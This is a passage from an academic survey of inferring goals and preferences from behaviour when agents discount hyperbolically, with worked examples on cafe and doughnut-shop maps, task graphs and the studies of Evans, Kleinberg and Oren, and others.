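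Even a large amount of data may contain no such pair. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) consider an observer who sees only when people complete a task with a deadline, such as filing a tax return. The net benefit of doing the task varies from day to day, and the observer can't see it. Someone who files on the last day may be procrastinating, or may have been waiting sensibly for a quieter day. They assume that the observer knows the exact probability of completion in each period and that the benefits always come from the same distribution. They prove that if the probability never falls as the deadline approaches, the completion probabilities are consistent with any β and δ, including β = 1, given a suitable distribution of benefits. This holds for both sophisticated and fully naive agents. In one example, an agent with β = 0.7 and an agent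 with no present bias behave almost identically because their costs follow different distributions.

Attitudes to risk can also make early actions harder to interpret. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) simulates an investor who can pay for one goal halfway through a period and another at the end. The hyperbolic investor achieves the first goal substantially more often than the exponential one. But strong risk aversion also leads the investor to secure a goal at the first opportunity, so an early purchase alone doesn't show whether hyperbolic discounting or risk aversion caused it.

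### How evidence fades with distance

The shortest-path result applies to agents that always choose the action they value most. Under softmax choice, the probability of an action also depends on how much more or less the agent values it than the alternatives, and these differences depend on the discount function even when the only reward is at the goal.

On a grid or in a corridor, a step the wrong way usually adds two steps to the journey, one out and one back. With a reward R at distance n, this detour costs the agent

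- hyperbolic: R/(1 + kn) − R/(1 + k(n + 2)) = 2kR / [(1 + kn)(1 + k(n + 2))], which is roughly 2R/(kn²) when n is large;
- exponential: Rγⁿ(1 − γ²).

The hyperbolic loss shrinks roughly with the square of the distance. The exponential loss shrinks geometrically, by the same proportion with each further step.

Suppose goals A and B lie in opposite directions, each n steps away and worth 10, and the agent can only step towards one or the other. If the agent plans as though it will make no later slips, one step towards A multiplies the observer's odds of A over B by exp(α · loss). The table uses α = 10.

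| Distance n | Loss, hyperbolic (k = 8) | Loss, exponential (γ = 0.9) | Odds multiplied by, hyperbolic | Odds multiplied by, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.099 | 1.25 | 2.7 | about 260,000 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.66 | 1.23 | about 750 |
| 20 | 0.0056 | 0.23 | 1.06 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.00096 | 0.0098 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.00024 | 0.00005 | 1.002 | 1.0005 |

At ten steps, a single move by the exponential agent is almost conclusive evidence of its goal, while a move by the hyperbolic agent provides very little evidence. Much of this difference comes from the parameters, because k = 8 makes every distant reward small. An observer who fitted α to each agent separately would probably estimate a larger α for the hyperbolic one.

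Changing α can't remove the difference in shape, though. Moving from ten steps away to a hundred divides the hyperbolic agent's loss by about 83 and the exponential agent's by about 13,000. Moving from ten steps to one multiplies the hyperbolic loss by 35 and the exponential loss by only 2.6. So if the two agents are equally careful at ten steps, the hyperbolic one is more careful both very far from the goal and very close to it. Its distant moves still carry a little information when the exponential agent's carry almost none, and its moves become informative much more abruptly near the goal.

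Slips also weaken the result in the corridor with the star. There the hyperbolic agent seeking A prefers the detour by only 0.012, so with α = 10 it steps left 53% of the time. If it is seeking B, it steps left 85% of the time. A step to the left is therefore only weak evidence for B, multiplying its odds by about 1.6, compared with about 33 for the exponential agent.

### Giving up halfway

Uneven step costs can change an agent's route. They can also lead it to start towards a goal and then stop, which never happens when all steps cost the same.

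In the gym example of Skalse and Abate, the naive agent joins because the first cost is low. Joining costs 1 and exercising costs 16, for benefits worth 30. If the total cost of 17 were split equally between the two steps, the full plan would be worth −8.5 − 8.5/2 + 30/3 = −2.75 at the outset, and no agent would begin.

What we can infer from a purchase depends on the type of agent. Let E be the value of the benefits. The full plan looks worthwhile at the outset if −1 − 16/2 + E/3 > 0, which means E > 27. Exercising looks worthwhile one step later if −16 + E/2 > 0, which means E > 32.

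| Agent | Buys if | Exercises after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | E is above 27 | Always |
| Naive | E is above 27 | Only if E is above 32 |
| Sophisticated | E is above 32 | Always |

A purchase by a sophisticated agent is stronger evidence than the same purchase by a naive one, because it shows that the agent values the benefits more highly and will go through with the exercise. The observer learns less when a sophisticated agent doesn't buy. With E = 30, it goes straight home, as would an agent that doesn't care about fitness, whereas a naive agent with the same tastes would have shown its interest by buying.

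An exponential agent that buys the membership always exercises, because its preferences don't change on the way.

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) introduced the network model of tasks described earlier, called a task graph, and used it to study naive agents. The agent counts the cost of its next step in full and multiplies all later costs by β. The paper's first example has β = 1/2 and three routes to the target.

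| Route | Step costs | Felt cost at the start | Felt cost at c | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a and b | 16, 2, 2 | 18 | – | 20 |
| Through c and d | 8, 8, 8 | 16 | 12 | 24 |
| Through c and e | 8, 2, 16 | 17 | 10 | 26 |

The agent steps to c because it plans to continue through d. Once at c, it prefers e, and ends up on the most costly of the three routes. There is only one target and no side reward, so uneven costs alone can make the agent depart from the plan behind its first step.

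When there is a reward at the target, the agent can also quit, and it does so if the perceived cost of finishing is more than β times the reward. Kleinberg and Oren's smallest example has a step that costs 1, then a step that costs 4, then a reward of 7. With β = 1/2, the perceived cost at the start is 1 + 2 = 3 and the perceived reward is 3.5, so the agent sets out. At the midpoint, the remaining step is immediate and its full cost of 4 exceeds 3.5, so the agent quits.

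Their longer example is a student on a three-week course with two projects to complete. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Completing the course is worth 16, and again β = 1/2, so the reward always feels like 8. Her plan changes twice:

- In week one, she plans to do one project in each of the remaining weeks, which feels like 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. She does no project this week.
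- In week two, doing one project now and one later feels like 4 + 2 = 6, but leaving both to the last week feels like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. She does no project this week either.
- In week three, doing both projects costs 9, which is more than 8. She drops the course.

If the instructor requires the first project by the end of week two, she completes the course. But with or without that deadline, she attends in the first week, does no project and intends to finish. Even an observer who knows her preferences perfectly would also need to know the deadlines to tell from that week whether she will pass. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which someone who understands the agent's bias tries to lead it through certain tasks without making it quit.

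An observer who doesn't know β has relatively few paths to consider. Kleinberg and Oren prove that as β runs from 0 to 1, the agent can take at most as many different paths to the target as there are steps in the graph, provided a fixed rule breaks ties. Without such a rule, ties can matter a great deal. In an example from *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021), Bob has to write reviews by Friday, at a cost of 6. Each day he can put them off by doing something else at a cost of 3. With β = 1/2, he perceives the cost of delay as 3 + 6/2 = 6, the same as writing the reviews now. If he tosses a coin each day, he may finish on Monday at a total cost of 6 or on Friday at a total cost of 18. Dementiev and colleagues show that chains of such ties can give a single agent exponentially many possible paths with different total costs.

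Slow early progress can come before either success or failure. Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima (2024), in *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias*, model a naive agent that must make a set amount of progress by a deadline to earn a reward. Progress of Δ in one period costs Δ^α, with α above 1, so cramming is expensive. Take ten periods, α = 2, and a goal and reward of 1 each. An agent without present bias does a tenth of the work in every period. Their formula gives the following progress for two biased agents:

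| Present bias | After period 1 | After period 5 | After period 9 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 3% | 20% | 55% | Finishes in period 10 |
| β = 0.1 | 1% | 7% | 24% | Gives up before period 10 |

The agent with β = 0.1 works towards the goal in nine periods out of ten but never reaches it. An observer who infers its goal in any of those periods will be right about what it is trying to do.

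Akagi and Kurashima (2026), in *Delta Matters*, extend this model to agents with δ below 1 and identify which of them can give up partway. For each δ, there is a threshold for β below which some combinations of goal and reward make the agent start and then quit. At or above the threshold, the agent either never starts or finishes, whatever the goal and reward. With α = 2, their bounds place the threshold between 0.50 and 0.71 when δ = 1, and between 0.67 and 0.78 when δ = 0.5. Steeper long-run discounting thus makes quitting possible at a milder present bias, even though an exponential discounter, with β = 1, never quits at any δ. In the field studies they cite, estimates of β range from about 0.5 to 0.9, and estimates of δ from about 0.90 to 0.99. For α = 2, that range of β extends from about the threshold's lower bound to well above the threshold, so the model doesn't imply that every present-biased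 person is prone to quitting. Akagi and Kurashima also compare a continuous-time model with hyperbolic discounting, where steep discounting likewise leads to abandonment.

Someone who sets the goal can exploit this. Akagi and Kurashima call a reward "exploitative" if the agent will work towards it but give up before obtaining it. In their model, such a reward can draw more work out of a strongly present-biased agent than any goal the agent would reach, but in the hyperbolic model such a reward never does this. The agent's early work correctly reveals the announced goal, even though the person who set it is counting on the agent not to reach it.

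Resolute and sophisticated agents both carry out the plan behind their first step, the sophisticated agent because its plan already allows for its later choices. A naive agent may abandon its plan, so an early action is evidence about the goal it is aiming for, which may differ from the goal it reaches. To predict the goal it will reach, the observer has to follow the plan forward and check at each later choice whether the agent will still prefer it.

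## Inferring the goal with a hyperbolic model of the agent

To predict what a naive agent will do, an observer needs to know how much the agent values each goal, how impatient it is and whether it foresees its own later choices. The observer rarely knows any of this. Evans and colleagues infer all of it at once by working out which combinations of values, impatience and foresight would have made the observed actions likely.

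### An agent as a list of unknowns

The method describes an agent by five components, θ = (p, U, Y, k, α):

- U gives the utility of each outcome before any discounting, and so contains the agent's underlying preference. The second utility that each restaurant brings, one step after arrival, lets the model represent food that is especially tempting from close by.
- p is what the agent believes about the world, such as the probability that a shop is open. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule as it sees more.
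- Y is the agent's type: it doesn't discount, or it discounts hyperbolically and is naive, or it discounts hyperbolically and is sophisticated.
- k is its impatience.
- α sets how reliably it picks the action it values most.

The observer starts with a prior probability for every θ. Evans and colleagues use independent uniform priors, so within fixed limits each value of each component is equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives

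P(θ | a₀, …, a_T) ∝ P(a₀, …, a_T | θ) · P(θ).

The likelihood of the action sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps,

P(a₀, …, a_T | θ) = P(a₀ | s₀, d = 0) · P(a₁ | s₁, d = 0) · … · P(a_T | s_T, d = 0).

Each factor is the softmax choice probability from the recursion for naive and sophisticated agents, with the counter d set to 0 because the agent actually took these actions. A naive agent may have expected to act differently at step five, but the observer scores that step by how the agent weighs its options when it gets there.

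Evans and colleagues compute the posterior by enumerating candidate agents. They replace each continuous component with a short list of values, and each combination of values is one candidate. For each candidate, the program runs the recursion to find the probability of every action in every position, then multiplies the candidate's prior by the probabilities of the actions the agent took. Dividing by the total over all candidates gives the posterior, which is exact for that grid of values. They wrote the model in WebPPL, a programming language that automates inference in such models. To add another bias, one changes the function that describes how the agent plans, without changing the inference.

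To find the probability that the agent prefers the cafe, the observer adds up the posterior probabilities of all candidates for which the cafe has the higher utility. To predict the agent's destination, the observer simulates each candidate from the agent's current position, resetting d to 0 at every step, and averages the results, weighting each by its candidate's posterior probability.

### Two observers of the same walk

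The map with two doughnut shops and a cafe is small enough that we can do the inference by hand. A doughnut is worth 10, and the observer considers two equally likely hypotheses: the cafe is worth 24, so the agent prefers it, or it is worth 8, so the agent prefers doughnuts. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the agent takes the best option at each fork with probability 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 split equally among the wrong options. The agent doesn't allow for these errors when it plans.

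One observer assumes the agent discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, and the other assumes it is a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1. The agent sets off towards the junction.

If the cafe is worth 24, this is the best first move under either assumption, so it has probability 0.95. If the cafe is worth 8, the best move under either assumption is to go to D1, the nearer doughnut shop. The junction is then one of two wrong options, with probability 0.025. Both observers reach the same belief that the agent prefers the cafe:

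0.5 · 0.95 / (0.5 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.025) = 0.974.

The two observers forecast different destinations. The exponential observer predicts that an agent that prefers the cafe will keep walking, so it forecasts the cafe with probability 0.974 · 0.95 + 0.026 · 0.05 ≈ 0.93. The hyperbolic observer predicts that an agent at the junction will prefer the doughnut whether the cafe is worth 24 or 8, so it forecasts D2 with probability 0.95.

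The agent turns into D2. For the exponential observer, this was an error if the cafe is worth 24 and the best choice if it is worth 8:

0.95 · 0.05 / (0.95 · 0.05 + 0.025 · 0.95) = 0.667.

For the hyperbolic observer, the turn had probability 0.95 on both hypotheses. It cancels out, and the belief doesn't move.

| | Assumes exponential, γ = 0.9 | Assumes naive hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the agent prefers the cafe, at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
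| The same, after the first move towards the junction | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Forecast of the destination | Cafe, 0.93 | D2, 0.95 |
| Belief that the agent prefers the cafe, after it enters D2 | 0.667 | 0.974 |

An observer who wants to predict where the agent will be in four steps, perhaps to meet it there, needs the right discount function from the first move. If the observer only wants to know what the agent likes, the choice of discount function makes no difference until the agent gives in to temptation. After that it makes a large difference, even though the agent's location is now visible.

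The hyperbolic observer learns nothing about the agent's preference at the junction, whatever the agent does there. If the agent had walked on to the cafe, the exponential observer's belief would have risen to 0.999, while the hyperbolic observer would have attributed this to an error and kept its belief at 0.974. All of the hyperbolic observer's evidence about preference comes from the first fork, where every reward was still some way off.

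The figure of 0.667 depends on the probabilities assigned to errors. Under exponential discounting, the finished walk contains exactly one mistake on either hypothesis. An agent that prefers the cafe makes it at the junction, with probability 0.05. An agent that prefers doughnuts makes it at the start, where the 0.05 is split between two wrong roads, so the mistake has probability 0.025. The two-to-one odds come entirely from that difference, so the exponential observer has little basis for its remaining confidence in the cafe.

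### Leaving the type open

Neither observer considered being wrong about the type of agent. Evans and colleagues treat the type as one more unknown, and the same small map shows what this adds. Take three types (exponential with γ = 0.9, naive with k = 1, sophisticated with k = 1) and the two cafe values, which makes six equally likely candidates. (Evans and colleagues have an agent that doesn't discount where this example has an exponential one.)

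| Candidate | Probability of going to the junction, then D2 | Probability of taking the long road |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, cafe worth 24 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| Exponential, cafe worth 8 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Naive, cafe worth 24 | 0.903 | 0.025 |
| Naive, cafe worth 8 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Sophisticated, cafe worth 24 | 0.024 | 0.95 |
| Sophisticated, cafe worth 8 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

Since the priors are equal, the posterior probability of each candidate is its entry divided by the column total. If the agent goes through the junction to D2, the probability that it is naive and prefers the cafe is 0.86, and the probability that it prefers the cafe, whether or not it is naive, is 0.93. One walk is enough to identify both the bias and the preference if the true agent is on the list.

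When the observer considers all six candidates, the first step onto the long road raises the probability that the agent prefers the cafe to 0.93, mostly because of the sophisticated candidate. If the observer leaves out the sophisticated type, every remaining candidate takes that road with probability 0.025, so the step leaves that probability at one half.

Uncertainty about the agent's type also makes the forecast less confident. After the first move towards the junction, the observer with six candidates is 96% sure that the agent prefers the cafe but only 52% sure that it will end up at D2. Exponential and naive agents are about equally likely at that point, and they take different routes from the junction. A resolute agent would behave like the exponential one on this map, so adding it as a candidate would lower the probability of D2 further.

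### Values and impatience trade off

Real observers have to consider more than two values for the cafe. Suppose the cafe could be worth 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 39, all equally likely, and the agent is naive with k = 1. The agent goes through the junction and enters D2.

| Value of the cafe | Grid values | Probability of the walk for each | Share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 6 | 0.024 | 6.5% |
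| 20 to 25 | 2 | 0.903 | 82.6% |
| Above 25 | 5 | 0.048 | 10.9% |

Since this agent reverses only if the cafe's value is between 20 and 25, the walk gives both a lower and an upper bound on that value, and the observer learns more about it than from an agent that walks to the cafe. Evans and colleagues find the same pattern in their example. Under their model, Alice's walk past the doughnut shop implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the doughnut, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she would have kept going.

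The range depends on k, which the observer doesn't know either. Leaving errors aside, these are the cafe values that would produce each walk:

| k | Naive agent ends at D2 | Sophisticated agent takes the long road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 to 20 | No value |
| 1 | 20 to 25 | 22.5 to 25 |
| 2 | 21.4 to 30 | 24.3 to 30 |

The observer has to infer the agent's impatience, k, and the cafe's utility together, because a more impatient agent would take the same walk only if the cafe were better. The posterior in Evans and colleagues for Beth, the sophisticated agent, covers values of k up to 2 and cafe utilities from about 4 to 16, and shows a similar tradeoff. If the cafe's utility is low, no value of k explains her detour well, because she would have gone straight for a doughnut. If it is very high compared with k, she could have walked past the doughnut shop without giving in, so she would not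 have needed the detour.

The model handles beliefs in the same way. In a variant of Beth's walk, a noodle shop near her route is closed, and she may not know it. She may have been heading for noodles and settled for the cafe. The model gives this explanation weight only where she both was fairly sure that the shop was open and likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, her liking for noodles has no effect on her route, so the observer learns nothing about how much she likes them.

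### Several walks by the same agent

Counting a person's choices over several days can mislead about what they prefer. Evans and colleagues give their model three walks by one agent on different maps. The agent ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once, and the walk to the cafe is Beth's long detour. The model's inferred probability that the agent prefers the cafe is 0.59 (±0.05). The detour is hard to explain unless the agent wanted the cafe and was avoiding temptation. One would also expect such an agent to visit a doughnut shop when temptation is hard to avoid, so the two visits fit the same explanation.

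A version of the model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. It has to treat the detour as noise, so its predictions of future choices are vague.

A probability of 0.59 is still close to even. It depends heavily on the prior for α, because a very noisy agent could have taken any of the three walks. Evans and colleagues report that the probability rises above 0.59 as they lower the prior probability of high noise. An observer who has learned from the agent's routine behavior how often it makes mistakes could therefore draw a firmer conclusion from the same three walks.

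### Do people make the same inferences?

Alice and Beth are characters drawn on a map, so their true preferences are unknown. Evans and colleagues test the model by comparing its inferences with people's, because they argue that people are good at judging what others want in simple, familiar situations.

Their first experiment had 120 participants in two groups, one that saw Alice's walk and one that saw Beth's. Both groups had already seen two episodes in which the agent went efficiently to the vegetarian cafe, and both knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants. Participants rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, they rated being tempted by the doughnut highest, ahead of wanting variety, preferring doughnuts and finding the cafe too far away. For Beth, they rated avoiding temptation highest, ahead of wanting variety, enjoying the walk and trying the noodle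 shop. So people recognise both kinds of agent, at least when temptation is one of the explanations offered and they have good reason to think that the agent likes the cafe.

In the second experiment, participants had neither advantage. They saw no earlier episodes, didn't know whether the agent was well informed, and wrote explanations in their own words. There were 31 participants for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into categories that correspond to properties of θ:

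- the agent doesn't know that the nearer doughnut shop is open (a belief below 0.15 that it is);
- the agent wrongly thinks that the noodle shop is open (a belief above 0.85);
- the agent likes the second doughnut shop more than the first;
- the agent is naive or sophisticated.

Each property's score is the probability of the observed walk given that property, averaged over everything else in θ. For each walk, the model's three highest-scoring properties were also the participants' top three. This is a fairly weak test, because with only four properties it means only that the model and the participants had the same one in last place.

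Both the model and the participants rated present bias below false beliefs and below a simple preference for one shop, even though the walks were drawn to illustrate present bias. Present bias scored lower because a naive agent takes Alice's route only if the cafe's value falls in a narrow range, and averaging over values outside that range lowers the score.

The grid of cafe values from 3 to 39 shows roughly how large this effect is. Averaged over all thirteen values, a naive agent with k = 1 goes through the junction to D2 with probability 0.17. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 that doesn't know D1 is open heads for D2 whenever the cafe is worth less than about 13.7. This covers four of the thirteen values, and the agent's average probability is 0.31. The false belief therefore explains the walk nearly twice as well, even though a naive agent with the right tastes explains it just as well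 as a misinformed one. The ratio depends on the range of values the observer considers plausible. If the observer knew the cafe was worth 24, the probability would be 0.90 for the naive agent and only 0.05 for the misinformed one.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two doughnut visits and judged which restaurant the agent prefers. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the cafe (95% confidence interval ±7 percentage points), compared with the model's 0.59.

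That interval runs from 47% to 61%, which includes an even split. It also seems too narrow. For 50 people, 7 points is about one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about ±14 points, or 40% to 68%. The two numbers are also hard to compare, because one is the share of people who gave an answer and the other is a degree of belief. If all 50 participants had been 59% sure of the cafe, all 50 should have chosen it. The result is still evidence against the idea that people assume an agent likes best what it chooses most often, because then nearly everyone would have picked the doughnut shop.

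These experiments support the claim that people use temptation to explain walks like these, and that a model that includes hyperbolic discounting can produce the same explanations. The experiments don't show that the inferences are correct. If people are too quick to explain behaviour by temptation, a model that matches their judgements makes the same mistake. Evans and colleagues name more realistic settings, and a better standard than human judgement, as priorities for further work.

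### Later models that infer biases and preferences together

The general idea has since become common. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a framework that covers most earlier methods. A planner turns parameters into behaviour, an inverse planner recovers parameters from behaviour, and the researcher decides which parameters to fix as a standard of good planning and which to learn. Hyperbolic discounting would fit in this framework, but the planners the paper lists use either an exponential discount factor or no explicit discounting.

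Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 also omits hyperbolic discounting. It is useful here for how it handles the same problem, that several biases and several preferences can explain the same action.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) use the model closest in structure to that of Evans and colleagues. Their agents are three language models playing games in which self-interest conflicts with a shared good. They represent an agent's preferences as weights on its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. They infer these weights together with five features of how the agent decides: an exponential discount factor, the probability of looking only one step ahead, the precision of its choices, a tendency to repeat its last action, and a rate of purely random choices.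 An agent that contributes little to the shared good may not care about the other player, may discount the future, or may not have looked ahead. They consider all three explanations and include the uncertainty about them in their estimates of what the agent values.

The one-step component can reproduce some effects of present bias. An agent that sometimes looks only one step ahead would sometimes turn into D2 at the junction, where the doughnut is one step away. But it would do so with the same probability however good the cafe is, whereas a naive hyperbolic agent turns into D2 only if the cafe's value is below a specific threshold.

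Abels and colleagues could also check their inferences against something closer to a known answer than Evans and colleagues had. They instructed the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities and compared the inferred weights with the instructions. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the game, but individual cases could be far off. For agents told to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on the environment was 0.98 in one game and 0.42 in another. The language models may not have followed the instruction in the second game, or the method may have inferred their priorities incorrectly, and it isn't possible to tell which from the choices alone.

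Their priors, unlike the uniform ones of Evans and colleagues, give the most probability to patient, careful, far-sighted choice, so the method attributes an action to a bias only when the data support it. An observer who used such priors for present bias would need to see more of Alice's walks before concluding that she is naive.

Economists also infer present bias along with preferences. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) tests its method on a million simulated agents that choose over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. To make the problem solvable, it assumes that two of the six states bring the same utility. The estimates of β and δ are imprecise, but they lie along a curve on which the product βδ stays roughly constant. This is a problem for forecasting, because an agent with β = 1 and δ = 0.4 has the same product but never abandons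 a plan.

All of these models assume that the agent's way of choosing stays the same while the observer watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object to this assumption in the work of Evans and colleagues, among others, and study agents that are still learning what they like. If the observer knows only that the agent's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can work out which action is best for the agent, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the agent values the others. If the agent instead makes softmax choices based on estimates that converge on its true rewards, the observer can recover those rewards from how often the agent takes each action. Someone who has given in at the junction several times may also learn to expect this and start taking the long road. An observer who assumes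 a fixed type Y would have to explain either the earlier walks or the later ones as errors.

### What joint inference costs to compute

Enumeration is exact, but the number of candidate agents grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Three kinds of restaurant with two utilities each give six unknown utilities. With ten values for each utility, ten each for k, α and one belief, and three types of agent, the grid would contain three billion candidates, and the program would have to solve a planning problem for each. Hyperbolic discounting also makes each planning problem larger. An exponential planner that ignores its own slips doesn't need the counter d, so it needs only one value for each action in each position, whereas a hyperbolic planner needs a separate value for every combination of position, action and imagined delay.

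One way to reduce the computation is to sample. Abels and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate agent to a neighbouring one and spends most of its time among candidates that explain the data well. It avoids listing the whole grid, but still has to solve the planning problem for each candidate it visits.

Another approach is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) do this in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*. They infer how many steps ahead an agent plans and how many facts it can hold in memory, in a task where the agent benefits from uncovering rewards on a branching tree before choosing a path. There are only six possible combinations, but the computation needed for exact planning grows exponentially with the number of steps the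 agent looks ahead. Their network replaces the exact calculation with a single pass, but it is much less accurate. On a tree five levels deep, exact inference picked the right combination 88% of the time and the network 46%, while random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

The compute-heavy planning can also be done once, in advance. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer which objects a driver tends to overlook. They use one driving policy that a standard graphics processor can train within a day, and imitate an inattentive driver by hiding vehicles from it. For ten traffic scenes, it took an hour to calculate how well the policy drives with different vehicles in view. After that, inferring three attention biases from twelve minutes of simulated driving took about three and a half minutes on a laptop.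 However, they assume the driver's rewards are known and leave inferring rewards and biases together to future work. Applying the same shortcut to present bias would require a policy that takes k and the values of the goals as inputs, since changing either changes the plan.

An observer tracking a moving agent in real time can update a running estimate after each action instead of starting again. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) does this for the agent's current goal and how closely the agent sticks to it. Before each new observation, the method accounts for the chance that the agent has switched goals. It then compares the observation with every goal, averaging over the possible degrees of adherence, and updates both estimates. As in the switching model of Baker and colleagues, the chance of a switch doesn't depend on what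 the agent is walking past.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, track the changing, mistaken beliefs of an agent whose memory fades. They use a particle filter, which keeps a collection of guesses about the agent and reweights them after each action. They nest one filter inside another to estimate the memory limit at the same time. In simulated navigation, this recovers the limit from at most 100 steps. A similar filter could update guesses about k, type and utilities during a walk. A naive agent would be simpler to track in one respect, because its bias doesn't change as it moves.

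*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a different approach that doesn't require specifying the bias. It collects behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known and learns the mapping from behaviour to reward directly. The main difficulty is gathering examples. In the case of people walking past doughnut shops, an observer would need to already know the preferences of some of them, though preferences are what the observer is trying to infer.

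## What happens when the observer assumes the wrong discounting

An observer who assumes that a hyperbolic agent discounts exponentially can misjudge its preferences, its destination and how predictable it is. The small maps used so far are enough to measure these errors. As before, the observer assumes that the agent takes its best option with probability 0.95.

Suppose an observer assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 and starts watching only at the junction. It thinks the cafe is equally likely to be worth 24 or 8, and then sees a naive agent turn into the doughnut shop D2. Under the observer's model, an agent that prefers doughnuts would make this turn, while one that prefers the cafe would make it only by mistake. The observer's belief that the agent prefers the cafe falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and to 0.003 after a second visit. If the cafe is really worth 24, each visit makes the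 observer more confident in the wrong answer. An observer with the right hyperbolic model stays at 0.5. In the earlier two-observer calculation, the exponential observer's belief fell less because that observer had also seen the agent pass up a nearer doughnut.

An observer that wrongly assumes exponential discounting can mistake a detour for pursuit of a different goal. In the corridor with A and B at opposite ends, a hyperbolic agent with k = 8 that seeks A takes its first step towards B to collect the side reward. The exponential observer then assigns 95% probability to B as the goal. It returns to even odds when the agent turns round, and assigns 95% probability to A only after the third step. The hyperbolic observer reaches that probability one step sooner and is never confidently wrong. The difference matters to anyone who has to act on the first step, and to designers who use such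 forecasts to place barriers.

The observer can also mistake preference reversals for noise. As noted earlier, an observer who assumes exponential discounting has to treat one of the agent's two choices on the way to D2 as a mistake. After ten identical walks, the observer's best estimate of the error rate is one half, so it can only predict even odds at a new fork with two roads, even though the agent behaved the same way every time.

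### When a biased agent reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured such errors for eight kinds of bias. They used simulated agents because nobody knows a real person's true rewards. They modelled each bias as a change to the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Their main tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and updated by Bayes' rule, and they scored it by how much probability it gave the true reward function.

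When the observer wrongly assumed softmax choice, it often did far worse than with the right model, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. The softmax observer concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other.

When the observer had the right model of the agent's bias, seven of the eight biases were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. In a driving task, the observer had to infer which of four reward functions a merging driver had. The four differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing (0.004 nats out of a possible 1.39). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left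 the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. This was worse driving, but it helped the observer infer their reward function, and the information gained rose to 0.70 nats.

The hyperbolic agent in these tests doesn't reverse its preferences, though. With no reward along the way, its recursion is V = V′/(1 + kV′), where V′ is the value one step later, so 1/V grows by k with every step of distance. Moving two rewards further away by the same number of steps adds the same amount to 1/V for each, so their ranking never changes.

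The cafe map can fill this gap. Let the cafe's value be a multiple of 3 from 3 to 39, with each value equally likely. Suppose the agent makes no slips and the observer knows exactly how it discounts.

| Agent | Where it goes, and for how many of the 13 values | Information from one walk |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | D1 for 5, cafe for 8 | 0.96 bits |
| Naive, k = 1 | D1 for 6, D2 for 2, cafe for 5 | 1.46 bits |
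| Sophisticated, k = 1 | D1 for 7, cafe by the long road for 1, cafe through the junction for 5 | 1.30 bits |

An observer who models the discounting correctly can learn more about the tastes of a present-biased agent than about those of an exponential one, because temptation splits the possible values into three groups instead of two. This doesn't always hold, since in the corridor the exponential agent reveals its goal first.

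The observer's model may not need to be exact. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who made the softmax assumption. On the cafe map, if k is 1 but the observer believes it is 1.2, the observer would conclude from a walk to D2 that the cafe is worth between 20.4 and 26.4. The correct range is 20 to 25.

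### How bad a small error can get

In the worst case, even a small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward function very wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies the same way, at 1 they rank them in opposite ways, and at about 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's exponential discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions make a difference, and for softmax agents as well as optimal ones.

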